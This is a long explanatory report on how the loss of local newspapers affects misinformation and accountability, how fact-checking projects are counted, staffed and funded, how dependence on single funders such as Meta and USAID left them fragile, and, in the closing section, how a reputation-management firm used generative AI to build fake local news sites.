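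Researchers who looked for a shift to other local sources didn't find one. When a paywall went up, time spent on the paper's website fell by nearly 30% within a year, and households didn't make up for it with local television sites or community platforms. The households in the study spent an average of about 15 seconds a month on Patch and Nextdoor combined. Gao and colleagues also found that newspaper closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use, which suggests that websites weren't replacing the newspapers.

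The clinic rumour would spread in Facebook groups, which are harder to study. Ang and colleagues found no significant increase in time on social media after a paywall went up, but households were already spending nearly nine hours a month there on their computers. The browsing records leave out phones, and they show only that someone visited Facebook, not whether they were reading a county group or looking at a cousin's photographs. People might have started relying on local groups for news without spending any more time on the site.

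### Do people believe more falsehoods?

Greene and colleagues found no evidence for the claim, often made by politicians and journalists, that people are exposed to more misinformation when a local paper closes. In counties without a newspaper, the median was 721 views of low-quality news sites per million web requests, compared with 1,302 in counties with one paper and 1,461 in counties with more. After adjusting for income, education, politics and other factors, they found no significant difference. Search engines and social media didn't send people in news deserts to such sites more often either.

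They also counted visits to partisan sites that political or corporate interests fund and present as local news. Critics call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. The sites had almost no traffic anywhere in 2021.

These results are strong evidence of what people visited but weaker evidence of what they believed. The researchers classified whole websites, so reading a false post about a clinic on Facebook would count as an ordinary visit to the site. The sample was people who use Edge on a computer and agree to share their data, and they are probably older than average. The study also can't show what would have happened if a county had kept its newspaper, because it compares places at one time and doesn't follow them through a closure.

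The most direct evidence on belief comes from Li and Wagner, who asked 2,063 people in 295 counties about false claims. People who relied on media from their own political side were more likely to believe falsehoods spread by that side's politicians, and this link was stronger in counties without a newspaper.

*When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (Dudley, 2026) is a column by the editor of a Seattle Times initiative that campaigns for local journalism. Its headline goes a little further than the research. Li and Wagner found that a missing newspaper strengthens the effect of partisan media, not that everyone in the county believes more lies. They also compared different people in different places, so some unmeasured feature of counties without papers could explain part of the result, although they ran several checks for this.

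Their finding is compatible with Greene and colleagues' result, because a politician's false claim can reach people through a cable channel or a large partisan site that would never appear on a list of low-quality websites. Wagner says much of the news from these outlets is accurate. The survey asked about falsehoods from party elites, so it didn't test whether people without a newspaper are more likely to believe an invented story about their own school board.

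Ang and colleagues came closer to answering that question with Gallup surveys that asked people whether local businesses were hiring or cutting jobs. They compared the answers with economic growth in each county. After the local paper introduced a paywall, people's answers became less accurate. Their answers about the national economy stayed about as accurate as before, and the local decline was concentrated among households earning less than $24,000 a year. County growth is a crude test of whether someone is right about local hiring, but the researchers did measure a change in what people knew about where they lived.

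In the same surveys, people felt safer after a newspaper put up a paywall, probably because they read fewer crime stories. The researchers didn't test whether people judged the danger more accurately as a result, but people might have if the newspaper had been exaggerating it.

Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News* summarises a study of 2010 to 2014 in which people were less likely to know who represented them in Congress after local political coverage declined. People who can't name their representative, or who vote by party label, may be easier to mislead, but both ideas are inferences. None of these studies measured whether people share more falsehoods after losing a local paper.

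### Watching officials and checking rumours

There is good evidence that daily newspapers restrain local governments and companies. After dailies closed, local governments' borrowing costs and corporate penalties rose, and they rose most where few or no other papers remained. The effect on borrowing costs was modest. The finance researchers studied only dailies, so it isn't clear how far the findings apply to rural weeklies.

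A small paper might be good at deterring official misconduct but poor at answering rumours, so a rise in bond yields after it closes is weak evidence of how many false claims go unanswered. Economists can study yields, penalties and votes partly because governments record them, but nobody keeps a comparable record of local rumours or of how long each one circulated before someone checked it.

Losing reporters may also make checking harder for everyone else. The Rural Blog's *Research shows that government transparency decreases without newspapers* (2025) describes a study in which governments were less open in answering public records requests in states with fewer newspapers. That is a correlation between states, and secretive governments might make it harder for newspapers to operate. But if losing newspapers does make governments less open, a resident or distant fact-checker who tries to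 do a missing reporter's work will have more trouble getting the documents.

Almost all of these studies also describe a period before generative AI. The US closures and newsroom cuts in the studies of borrowing, corporate penalties and voting took place between 1995 and 2015. The Brazilian closures run to 2021, and Ang and colleagues' browsing records end in 2020. Greene and colleagues' data end fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their reassuring finding that hardly anyone visited fake local news sites therefore describes 2021, when it took more effort than it does now to fill such a site with believable stories about one county.

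## How many fact-checkers are there, and do they cover local claims?

Nobody keeps a record of local rumours, but the Reporters' Lab at Duke University in North Carolina has tracked fact-checking projects around the world since 2014. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reported 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025 and a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. The US total fell from 65 to 61.

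This fall is fairly small, leaving the total about 6% below its peak and more than double the roughly 180 projects that existed at the end of 2016. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, called the losses incremental and pointed out that the lab had counted only 419 projects in 2020. But growth had already stalled. The total barely changed in 2023 and 2024, compared with a net gain of 79 projects in 2019.

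### What Duke counts as a project

Duke's list includes only non-partisan projects that publish regularly. They may test claims by public figures, debunk online rumours or track whether politicians keep their promises (Adair and Stencel, 2016, *How We Identify Fact-Checkers*). The researchers also consider whether a project examines statements from all sides, reaches conclusions about specific claims, names its sources and discloses its funding.

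One organisation can account for several projects in Duke's count. PolitiFact, a fact-checking newsroom at the Poynter Institute, has partnerships with news outlets in several states, and Duke counts these separately. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is also part of Poynter and holds its members to a code of principles, generally counts only the parent organisation. Duke also keeps election-only projects on the active list if they have returned over several elections, so some of the 61 US projects may have published little in 2025.

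Past totals change because the researchers find projects they had missed and add them to earlier years. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, counted 451 projects at the end of 2024, a figure revised to 464 a year later. Subtracting the end-of-2025 total of 441 from the old 451 gives a loss of ten projects in 2025, but the like-for-like loss was 23. The 2025 figures will probably change too. New projects are presumably the easiest to miss, so the count of ten launches may be too low, although it would take many late discoveries to erase the loss of 23.

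### Fewer staff and fewer topics

Counts of fact-checking projects don't show whether those projects are gaining or losing staff. The best information on staffing comes from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, a little over three-quarters of the network's members. In 2025, 38.3% of them cut full-time staff and 23.4% added some. The year before, only 14.9% had made cuts and 42.6% had grown. Nearly 62% have ten or fewer full-time employees, so a single departure costs them at least a tenth of their full-time staff.

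They also covered fewer topics. The share that checked claims about public health fell from 95.6% to 86.1%, and the share for elections and politics fell from 95.6% to 87.6%. Historical claims (59.9% to 40.1%) and climate science (75.2% to 55.5%) fell most, and every other topic on the list fell too. Respondents only ticked the topics they had covered, so a desk that went from forty health checks to two would show no change, and the amount of checking may have fallen further than these percentages. But many countries held national elections in 2024, which probably raised that year's figure for politics. Enock Nyariki, who wrote up the survey, leaves open whether teams were short of people or had chosen to specialise.

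Duke also counts articles that carry ClaimReview, a tag many fact-checkers add so that search engines can recognise their work. Fact-checkers tagged about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, about 6% fewer than in the same months of 2024. The number of projects had fallen by only about 2% by then, so either the remaining projects were publishing less or the ones that closed had published more than average.

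### Who checks the mayor?

These worldwide figures don't show whose claims fact-checkers examine. The most detailed answer for the United States comes from the 2022 elections. In *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, Stencel, Ryan and colleagues (2023) identified 50 state and local fact-checking projects in 25 states and the District of Columbia. Between 1 January and Election Day, these projects published 976 fact-checks covering more than 1,300 claims.

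| Office | Number of officials | Officials checked | Share | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors | 50 | 19 | 38% | 130 |
| US senators | 100 | 16 | 16% | 61 |
| US representatives | 435 | 33 | 8% | 96 |
| State legislators | 7,386 | 47 | 0.6% | 77 |
| Mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people | more than 1,400 | 7 | 0.5% | 11 |

Stencel and colleagues give no figures for county commissioners, school board members or mayors of smaller towns, who were presumably even less likely to be fact-checked.

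The projects averaged about 20 fact-checks each in ten months, or two a month. An editor with room for only two a month will sensibly check the people whose claims affect the most readers. A false figure at a school board meeting may take just as long to check as one in a governor's speech, but it matters in only one district. The Gazette in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, published two articles that each checked ten claims from a speech by Governor Kim Reynolds. Together, they covered nearly twice as many claims as all 50 projects checked from mayors.

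Some of the 99.5% of mayors with no counted fact-checks may still be corrected, because the researchers excluded explanatory stories that didn't analyse a specific claim or reach a conclusion. That would rule out a story like Fierro's on the Saline County home health programme, which explained how the programme worked without rating anyone's statement. In a town with a newspaper, much of the checking probably happens through such stories. When the paper closes, residents lose that checking, and a fact-checking desk in the state capital is unlikely to notice a rumour about their clinic.

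The Duke Reporters' Lab called states without any local fact-checkers "fact deserts". Its first count, in *Fact deserts leave states vulnerable to election lies* (2022), found 29. A few months later the number was 25, because the researchers had found more projects, not because any had started after the election.

### What has changed since 2022

In February 2025 Tegna, the broadcaster that Nexstar has since bought, closed the national team behind VERIFY, its fact-checking brand, and laid off the journalists. NewscastStudio's *Tegna disbands national Verify fact-checking team, journalists laid off* (2025) traces VERIFY to a 2015 company meeting and describes it as an attempt to improve trust in local news. Individual stations can still produce VERIFY reports, but Ryan found fewer were taking part.

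The Washington Post's Fact Checker column ended that summer after almost 20 years, when its main author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout and the paper didn't replace him. Kessler had written more than 3,000 fact-checks by his own count, according to CJR's *Glenn Kessler Believes Fact-Checkers Are Getting Easier to Ignore* (2025). The column dealt mainly with national politics, so its end had little direct effect on the checking of local claims, such as those about a school board.

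PolitiFact, meanwhile, expanded for the 2026 elections, with partner newsrooms in nine states, including Ohio and New Hampshire, which Stencel and colleagues had singled out as fact deserts (Sanders, 2026, *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*). But PolitiFact aimed the partnerships at Senate and governor's races, and its Ohio partner, the Cincinnati television station WLWT, had one of each to cover. FactCheck.org, another national project, followed toss-up congressional races (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026, *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms*). So a state can stop being a fact desert even if no one checks its state legislators. Duke's later censuses count projects, not the politicians they check, so they can't show whether the shares in the table have improved.

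The most promising development for local claims is Gigafact, a nonprofit that trains nonprofit newsrooms to publish "fact briefs", short articles that answer a factual question with yes or no. Gigafact's *Our Impact* lists 20 partner newsrooms and more than 2,500 briefs. Recent partners include the CT Mirror in Connecticut, the North Dakota News Cooperative and San José Spotlight in California. According to Gigafact, newsrooms that used freelancers spent $1,000 to $2,000 a month on their briefs. That is between a quarter and a half of a local reporter's salary.

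A Reddit user claimed that a Chinese company owned all the tollways in North Texas. The Fort Worth Report checked the claim and published a brief explaining that it was false, although a Spanish company manages the roads. The brief drew more than 21,000 views, and the user eventually deleted the post.

That rumour suited the format. Under Gigafact's *Guidelines, Principles & Methodologies*, a newsroom must be able to answer the question with a definite yes or no from publicly available sources, and explain the answer in 150 words or fewer. It normally needs at least two reputable sources and an editor's approval, and the claim must have attracted at least moderate public attention.

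The clinic rumour would be harder to check. Whether commissioners are about to close a clinic may have no definite answer until they vote, and the only evidence before then may be a conversation after a meeting. The rules accept an emailed statement if the newsroom posts it online, so a brief could quote the county's written denial. But a denial can mislead on its own, as the one from Phebe Hospital in Liberia would have. A fact brief has room for a line of context, but someone has to do the reporting to find it.

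Gigafact also needs an existing newsroom to train. In a county without one, residents depend on a partner newsroom elsewhere in the state to check local rumours.

### Does the threat of a fact-check make politicians more careful?

Fact-checkers who rarely check state legislators might still influence them if the legislators think they could be checked next. Nyhan and Reifler tested this before the November 2012 election with 1,169 legislators in nine states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate (*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, 2014).

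Nyhan and Reifler chose about a third of the legislators at random and sent each of them three letters between August and October. The letters told them that PolitiFact was operating in their state, described how a bad rating could hurt a politician's reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. Other legislators received placebo letters, which mentioned a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements but not fact-checking, in case people behave better when they know someone is watching. The rest received nothing. The placebo letters made no significant difference, so Nyhan and Reifler compared the legislators they had warned with everyone else.

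They then looked for public criticism of each legislator's accuracy, meaning either a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or an article or blog post that questioned a specific claim. They found such criticism for 2.8% of the legislators who got no warning and 1.3% of those who did.

The warning therefore appears to have cut criticism by more than half, but the result depends on roughly six politicians. Five of the warned legislators drew criticism, and about eleven would have at the other legislators' rate. The statistical evidence is also borderline. Nyhan and Reifler calculated a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the letters had no effect) of 0.028, using a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.056, just outside the conventional 5% threshold. For PolitiFact ratings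 alone, the difference wasn't significant even with the one-sided test.

The numbers are so small because hardly anyone checks state legislators. PolitiFact's affiliates rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the study period, and 18 of those ratings were "half true" or worse. Reporters cover legislators much less than members of Congress, and most of what legislators say at a local business lunch never reaches a fact-checker. The experiment therefore measured whether anyone caught a legislator making a doubtful claim, which happens much less often than legislators make such claims. If a letter persuaded a legislator to stop exaggerating at unreported events, the data wouldn't show it.

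The warned legislators don't seem to have said less in public. They appeared in about as many news articles as the others and had about as many pages on their websites. They may have made vaguer statements that were harder to check, which Nyhan and Reifler didn't measure. Some were probably annoyed, since only 21% signed and returned an enclosed postcard acknowledging the letter, compared with 34% of those who received the placebo.

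Every state in Nyhan and Reifler's 2012 experiment already had a PolitiFact affiliate, so their letters tested the effect of reminding legislators about fact-checkers, not the effect of having them. The threat of being fact-checked also has to be real. Ohio was one of the nine states in the experiment. New Hampshire had an affiliate too, but Nyhan and Reifler left it out because one of them worked there. By 2022, Duke found no regular local fact-checking in either state, so an Ohio legislator had much less reason to fear being checked than in 2012.

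### Who sees a fact-check?

A fact-check can't change many minds if the people who saw the false claim never see the correction. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) compared the spread of false election stories with fact-checks of them, and found that the fact-checks' limited reach was one of their main weaknesses.

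Deterrence partly answers this objection, because even if few constituents read a bad rating, a legislator may worry that an opponent will quote it in an advertisement. Fact-checkers' audiences also seem to be growing. In the IFCN survey, 62% of organisations said theirs grew in 2025, and only 13.9% said it shrank. Most named short videos among the best ways to reach new people. Almost all publish their fact-checks for free, so they don't lose readers to paywalls as newspapers did.

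But these are the organisations' own reports, and the published results don't include audience sizes, so an increase from 1,000 people to 1,200 counts the same as one from one million to two million. They also don't show whether the new viewers had seen the false claim or watched a video as far as the verdict. The organisations are spread across 71 countries, and few are likely to be checking claims about a single county. PolitiFact's figure for its 2026 partners, nearly 40 million people, is a Nielsen estimate of how many people the partners can reach, not how many saw a fact-check.

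Fact briefs provide some local evidence. About 83% of views of the Fort Worth Report's tollway brief came from search, so many of those readers were probably looking for the answer. Stencel and colleagues cite the managing editor of Wisconsin Watch, another Gigafact partner, as saying that eight of its ten most popular stories in November 2022 were fact briefs. Gigafact reports that the median brief gets 21% more traffic than comparable articles. However, Gigafact chose the tollway example and wants more newsrooms to join. None of these figures compares a brief's audience with the rumour's.

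A large audience doesn't guarantee that a fact-checking project will survive, either. Kessler said the column regularly drew more readers than anything else on the Post's site, according to Indicator's *The Washington Post's Fact Checker leaves newspaper with future of column uncertain*, but the Post dropped it.

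## Why does relying on one funder make these institutions fragile?

The Washington Post could end a popular fact-checking column because it was the column's only funder. Many fact-checking organisations also depend on one outside funder. Single-funder dependence means getting half or more of revenue from one source. Newspapers can have this problem too, as when the Aurelia Star in Iowa closed after one county board stopped buying public notices from it, but the best figures are for fact-checkers.

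### How many depend on one source?

In February 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members about their 2025 finances, and 137 organisations answered the questions about revenue. For 78 of them (56.9%), the largest source supplied at least half of their income. For 34.3% of the 137, it supplied at least three-quarters. Only 15 organisations got 24% or less from their largest source.

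In the same survey, 67.2% of organisations described their financial position as "vulnerable" and 8.8% as "in crisis", which covered trouble meeting payroll or possible closure within six months. The combined 76% is weaker evidence than it looks because the survey's definition of "vulnerable" gave dependence on a single funder as an example, so a comfortable organisation with one loyal funder might have chosen it.

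Members that closed before February 2026 couldn't answer, so the survey probably misses some of the worst cases. It may also exaggerate the danger for some desks. About a third of respondents belong to for-profit media companies that might rescue them, but their answers left out the parent company's budget.

The word "source" is ambiguous too. The survey listed grants as one category, so an organisation with five grants from five foundations may have counted them as a single source. The figures for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and pays fact-checkers to review posts on them, are clearer. Thirty-two of the 78 organisations, about two-fifths, said Meta's programme provided more than half their revenue.

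### Averages that add up to 128%

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations taking part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |

The fall in Meta's share is the survey's most striking figure, but the averages are odd. Each organisation had to divide its revenue into shares totalling 100%, so the averages should total 100% too. The eleven published for 2025 total 128.3%, and the three in the table for 2024 already total more than 100%.

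The most likely explanation is that each average excludes organisations that left a line blank instead of entering zero. Suppose one desk gets all its money from Meta and leaves the grants line blank, while another gets half from Meta and half from grants. The average share from Meta is 75%. The average share from grants should be 25%, but excluding the blank raises it to 50%, so the two averages add up to 125%.

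In answer to a separate question about Meta, 75 organisations placed its share of their revenue in a band, such as 26–50%. Their average is about 49% using the middle of each band, and above 38% even using the bottom. The published figure of 34.3% is therefore too low to be the average among Meta's partners. Across all 137 organisations, counting the others as zero, the average is about 27%, or 31% if ten that weren't sure received the same average share as the 75. The published figure seems to mix Meta's partners with only some of the other organisations.

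The fall from 45.5% is hard to interpret. Ryan described the 2024 figure as an average for organisations in the programme, and if the 2025 figure covers a broader group, some of the fall comes from averaging over different organisations. Meta's share probably did fall, since fewer organisations took part and Meta was paying many of them less. The finding that 56.9% rely on one source comes from a different question, so the problem with the averages doesn't affect it.

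### How long reserves last

Suppose a fact-checking desk spends $400,000 a year, earns the same amount, and has $100,000 in the bank. One programme provides 75% of its income. If that programme ends and nothing else changes, the desk loses $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, and runs out of money in four months. If the programme had provided 25%, the desk would lose about $8,300 a month and run out in twelve months.

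If a desk that breaks even loses a funder, the number of months it can keep going at its current spending is its months of reserves divided by the share of income lost. With three months of reserves, a desk that loses 75% of its income can last four months, and one that loses 25% can last twelve. Twelve months is enough time to apply for a grant, wait for a decision and apply elsewhere if rejected, but four months may not be enough for one application.

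The first desk could also halve its spending on the day the programme ended. It would lose $100,000 a year and run out of money after twelve months, ignoring redundancy pay, but it would have about half as many people checking claims. A community can lose a lot of its ability to check claims this way without any institution closing.

Myth Detector, a fact-checking site in the country of Georgia, relied on one funder even more than the first desk did. According to its *Financial Report 2024* (2025), Meta paid it $132,000, or 84.1% of its income. The other $24,965 came from the Poynter Institute to help its website rank better in search engines, so the site probably couldn't have used much of it for salaries. Its major expenses were about $78,000, roughly half its income. If it saved the rest, it could have covered those expenses for another year with no income. Its low costs may therefore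 have made it less fragile than one would expect from its reliance on Meta.

### One decision, many desks

A desk's own accounts don't show how many others rely on the same funder. If ten desks like the first one each have a different funder, and every funder has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, then on average one desk a year loses its funder. If all ten share a funder, the average is still one a year, but in most years no desk loses its funder, and about once a decade all ten lose $300,000 at the same time.

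Suppose that foundations have $600,000 a year to spare for emergencies. That is usually enough to replace whatever the desks lose if they have separate funders. But if all ten share one funder and it stops paying, they need $3 million in the same month, and eight of them get nothing. Correlated losses like these are worse than separate losses because every desk is competing for the same replacement money.

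Much of the fact-checking field depended on Meta. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, were in its programme in early 2025, according to Ryan. On 7 January that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the programme would end in the United States. In a video, he called fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said their work had contributed to censorship. Fact-checkers told NPR that Meta decided what happened to the posts they reviewed (Michigan Public, 2025). *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly article, describes the decision as a way to win favour with right-wing politicians and avoid regulation. Under either explanation, a single desk could have done little to keep its contract.

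In the United States, Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system copied from X. Users write corrective notes and rate each other's, and a note appears publicly only when people who usually disagree find it helpful.

Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States. In January 2026, Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reported that Meta had renewed many contracts until the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. These cuts can do some of the same damage as Meta ending its funding. If Meta cut its payment to the hypothetical desk by 40%, the desk would lose 30% of its income and its reserves would last ten months.

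In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The notes aren't public during the test, and fact-checking continues, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta wrote on its status page, *Community Notes*, that it would move away from fact-checkers in those countries once it was confident in the system, but gave no date. It said nothing was changing elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, asked it not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

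The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) predicted that Meta would end its fact-checking programme worldwide by 2026. That was too pessimistic, but a fact-checker in Bogotá now has to plan for Meta's exit without knowing when it will happen.

### A grant can't replace a label

Besides paying fact-checkers, Meta gave them a way to reach people who had seen a false claim. When a fact-checker rated a Facebook post false, Meta labelled it, linked to the fact-check and showed the post to fewer people. Software then applied the label to copies of the same claim. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) counted 49.3 million pieces of content with these labels in the European Union during 2025. In the United States, Community Notes had produced about 50,000 published notes in a year and a half.

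The comparison is rough, partly because Meta's software can label thousands of copies after a single fact-check. Mündges also coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, many of whom Meta pays. But the gap is a thousandfold, over a shorter period. Mündges's explanation is plausible, since contributors have to agree on a note before it appears.

Researchers at Sciences Po in Paris have tested whether the labels make a difference. One of them worked as a fact-checker at AFP, the French news agency, for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded 944 false or misleading stories that the team considered. The stories AFP checked spread less on Facebook afterwards than similar ones it left alone. AFP sometimes left a story alone because it couldn't find definitive evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a foundation that replaces Meta's payment can keep a fact-checker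 employed but can't label Facebook posts.

### Two funders can behave like one

Logically, a British company that combined human fact-checkers with AI, had two large customers, Meta and TikTok, and had raised nearly £30 million from investors. Both platforms stopped working with it, and in July 2025 a company run by one of its former directors bought its technology and brand. UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reported that the sale, which Logically had arranged as part of insolvency proceedings, preserved more than 50 full-time jobs. But Logically's Irish-based fact-checking operation, Logically Facts, stopped publishing that year after losing the platforms' money, according to Ryan.

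Losing the contracts may not be the whole explanation. West, in an opinion piece for The Spectator, noted that former employees blamed strategic errors, which can ruin a company however many customers it has. But Logically's two biggest customers were both social media companies, facing similar political pressure and doubts about whether fact-checking was worth paying for, so having both offered less protection than having one platform and, say, a university.

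West also wrote that Google had been scaling back fact-checking on its platforms. Google's money reached many fact-checkers indirectly through the Global Fact Check Fund, which the International Fact-Checking Network runs. Google and its subsidiary YouTube gave $13.2 million to create the fund in 2022. A fact-checking desk with a contract from Meta and a grant from the fund would appear to be funded by a technology company and a journalism nonprofit, although the money for both came from technology companies.

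The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center lost its main source of revenue, Meta, while a sister organisation with the same leader lost money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Francisco (2026), in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, reported that the centre has since worked with companies and with the police, on misinformation related to scams. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, called the police project a success but said keeping the outlet going had been "a huge, huge challenge". Although one funder was a social media company and the other a foreign aid agency, both withdrew after the same American election.

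### When a government stops paying

The end of USAID's support for journalism was a larger shock than Meta's exit. The United States had allocated $268 million to independent media and the free flow of information for 2025, according to ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025). *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance* (Sabet and Abbott, 2026) puts earlier annual spending at between $135 million and $248 million, depending on the measure. It identifies 54 USAID projects mainly intended to strengthen independent media. The Trump administration cancelled all of them except a small one in Cuba and stopped some payments for work already done.

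Reserves did not always help much. CommBox's *The USAID Crisis and Funding the Future of Independent Media* describes how Slidstvo.info, a Ukrainian investigative outlet, lost 80% of its funding in a single day. The money came through two intermediaries, but both were passing it on from the same government. Both told Slidstvo.info to stop work at once and not to spend the grant money already in its account, so its bank balance overstated how long it could keep going.

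Sabet and Abbott surveyed 177 media outlets and support organisations in 41 countries. The median recipient of US money lost about 40% of its annual revenue and went from 16 employees to ten. The median number of journalists fell less steeply, from eight to six, so many outlets seem to have protected reporting jobs when they could. These are the organisations' own estimates, and Sabet and Abbott used to work at USAID. But their figures are broadly in line with Free Press Unlimited's *The "Authoritarian Utopia"* (2026), a Dutch press freedom group's survey of 57 organisations that covered cuts by all donors. Just over a quarter of those organisations had lost more than half their budgets.

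Other donors didn't make up the difference. Nearly half of Sabet and Abbott's respondents received less from other international donors in 2025, and only 22% received more. In the invented example, foundations always had $600,000 available, but in 2025 the emergency money was shrinking just as hundreds of outlets started asking for it.

Free Press Unlimited's partners said that community media serving rural areas had suffered most, because larger city outlets could sell some advertising. A radio station in a rural part of Jordan with no other media warned that it might close.

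American public broadcasters had a similar experience at home. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money on to local radio and television stations. The corporation later shut down. Congress had traditionally approved this money two years in advance, partly to protect stations from political retaliation, so stations could reasonably have treated it as their most secure income.

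The same cut does more damage to a rural station than to a city one. Suppose a city station with a budget of $10 million and a rural station with a budget of $600,000 each lose a $300,000 federal grant, and each has three months' reserves. The city station loses 3% of its income, and its reserves could cover the gap for more than eight years. The rural station loses half its income and uses up its reserves in six months. It also has far fewer listeners to ask for donations.

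The rural station might stay on air by dropping its local reporter and broadcasting only national programmes, but then no reporter would attend county commission meetings.

### Why accept the money?

The managers who signed these contracts may have had good reason to do so. Meta's programme began in 2016, and the number of fact-checking projects worldwide more than doubled over the next eight years. Most projects weren't in the programme, so it doesn't account for all of that growth, but many of its partners would otherwise have been much smaller or wouldn't have existed.

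With the programme, the invented desk spends $400,000 a year on checking. Without it, the desk could have been a $100,000 operation from the beginning, which is probably one or two people. If the programme lasts five years, the larger desk does $2 million worth of work before the money stops, which would take the smaller one twenty years. A funder that might leave is still worth having if the desk would otherwise stay small, but it would be a mistake for the desk to sign a long office lease and save nothing.

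The number of fact-checking projects worldwide has fallen only slightly despite Meta's US exit. Jacobson noted that many of the programmes Meta supports overseas were still operating, "at least for now".

Finding more funders also takes time. Suppose the desk replaces its one programme with five grants, and each takes three weeks a year to apply for, manage and report on. That is 15 weeks of work, or about 6% of a five-person team's time, and it tends to fall on the editor who would otherwise be approving fact-checks. More than a third of the organisations in the network's survey have five or fewer full-time employees.

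Donations alone rarely provide enough. Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, studied 20 organisations and told fact-checkers at a conference in June 2026 that only two or three lived on donations, and that two of those were developing paid products. Erdelyi suggested selling services to businesses, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers or training staff at clinics. These customers may be more reliable than a platform, but an insurer is unlikely to pay for reporting on a county commission's budget decisions.

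### Influence without leaving

A funder can also shape what an organisation checks, even if it never withdraws. This risk is separate from the risk of losing the money. A foundation that provides 80% of a desk's income through one unrestricted ten-year grant has little say over which stories the desk covers, although the desk will be in serious trouble when the grant ends. Five foundations that each pay for a particular project may leave the desk financially secure but with hardly any time for subjects it chooses itself.

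A funder can influence what fact-checkers cover without interfering in a particular story. Meta, for example, discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country, according to Mündges. It has also long exempted politicians' own posts from its fact-checking programme. A desk that depended on Meta therefore had a financial reason to check viral hoaxes before a mayor's claims.

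There is some evidence that fact-checkers' priorities changed as Meta's funding shrank. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, the share of organisations that focused mostly on non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% in 2024 to 24.1% in 2025, while the share that focused mostly on political claims rose from 11% to 19%. The survey doesn't show whether the organisations that changed focus were the ones losing Meta's money, and some may have changed for other reasons. But the shift is what one would expect if Meta's payments had been drawing fact-checkers towards hoaxes.

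Grants can have a similar effect, even when an outlet has several. Free Press Unlimited's partners said that competition for fewer grants was pushing them to follow donors' priorities more closely, sometimes at the expense of local needs. Some of the remaining donors pay for reporting on specific subjects, such as climate change, labour rights or digital governance. An outlet with four climate grants from four foundations would lose most of its income if foundations lost interest in climate. Meanwhile, it would have no funding to check a rumour about a local clinic.

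Readers can only judge this sort of influence if they know the funding terms. The network requires its members to disclose who funds them, but contracts can keep the details private. In XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, Marcel Kiełtyka of the Polish fact-checking organisation Demagog declined to discuss the details of its work for Meta, citing a confidentiality clause.

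## What local falsehoods has generative AI made cheap?

Readers of the South Florida Standard, a news site that appeared around the start of 2026, had no way to find out who ran it. Its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, was supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah whose team published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Neither Delgado nor the reporters existed. Generative AI had produced their headshots and biographies, and the articles under their names.

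### An invented newsroom

The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026) describes how journalists traced the site. Much of its content seems to have been articles from Florida Politics, a real website, rewritten by AI. Many of the stories therefore described real events, such as the state budget dispute, but the newsroom was fabricated.

When a reporter emailed the site, its administrators replied without giving their names and said AI had generated the staff's names at random. The Florida Trib, working with the podcast Question Everything, then asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor and web developer, to examine the site's source code. The code matched that of two other supposed news outlets, the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California. It also contained links to The Discoverability Company, which helps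 clients improve what people find when they search for them online.

At least nine of the reporters' names across the three sites matched those of people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The company's founder, Drew Chapin, had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021 and now advises others on burying unwelcome search results. A batch of articles by a "reporter" with a client's name could push an old story about a conviction down the search results, though Chapin wouldn't confirm whether any of the nine were clients.

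Chapin admitted running 17 such sites and called them a six-month experiment, although one dates to 2023. Chapin built another for a reporter, using a $10 domain name and a brief prompt. Within 15 minutes it had a mission statement, fake staff with email addresses, and articles. Kevin DeLuca, who studies the political economy of media at Yale, said a campaign could pay to place an article on a site like this whenever it needed good publicity.

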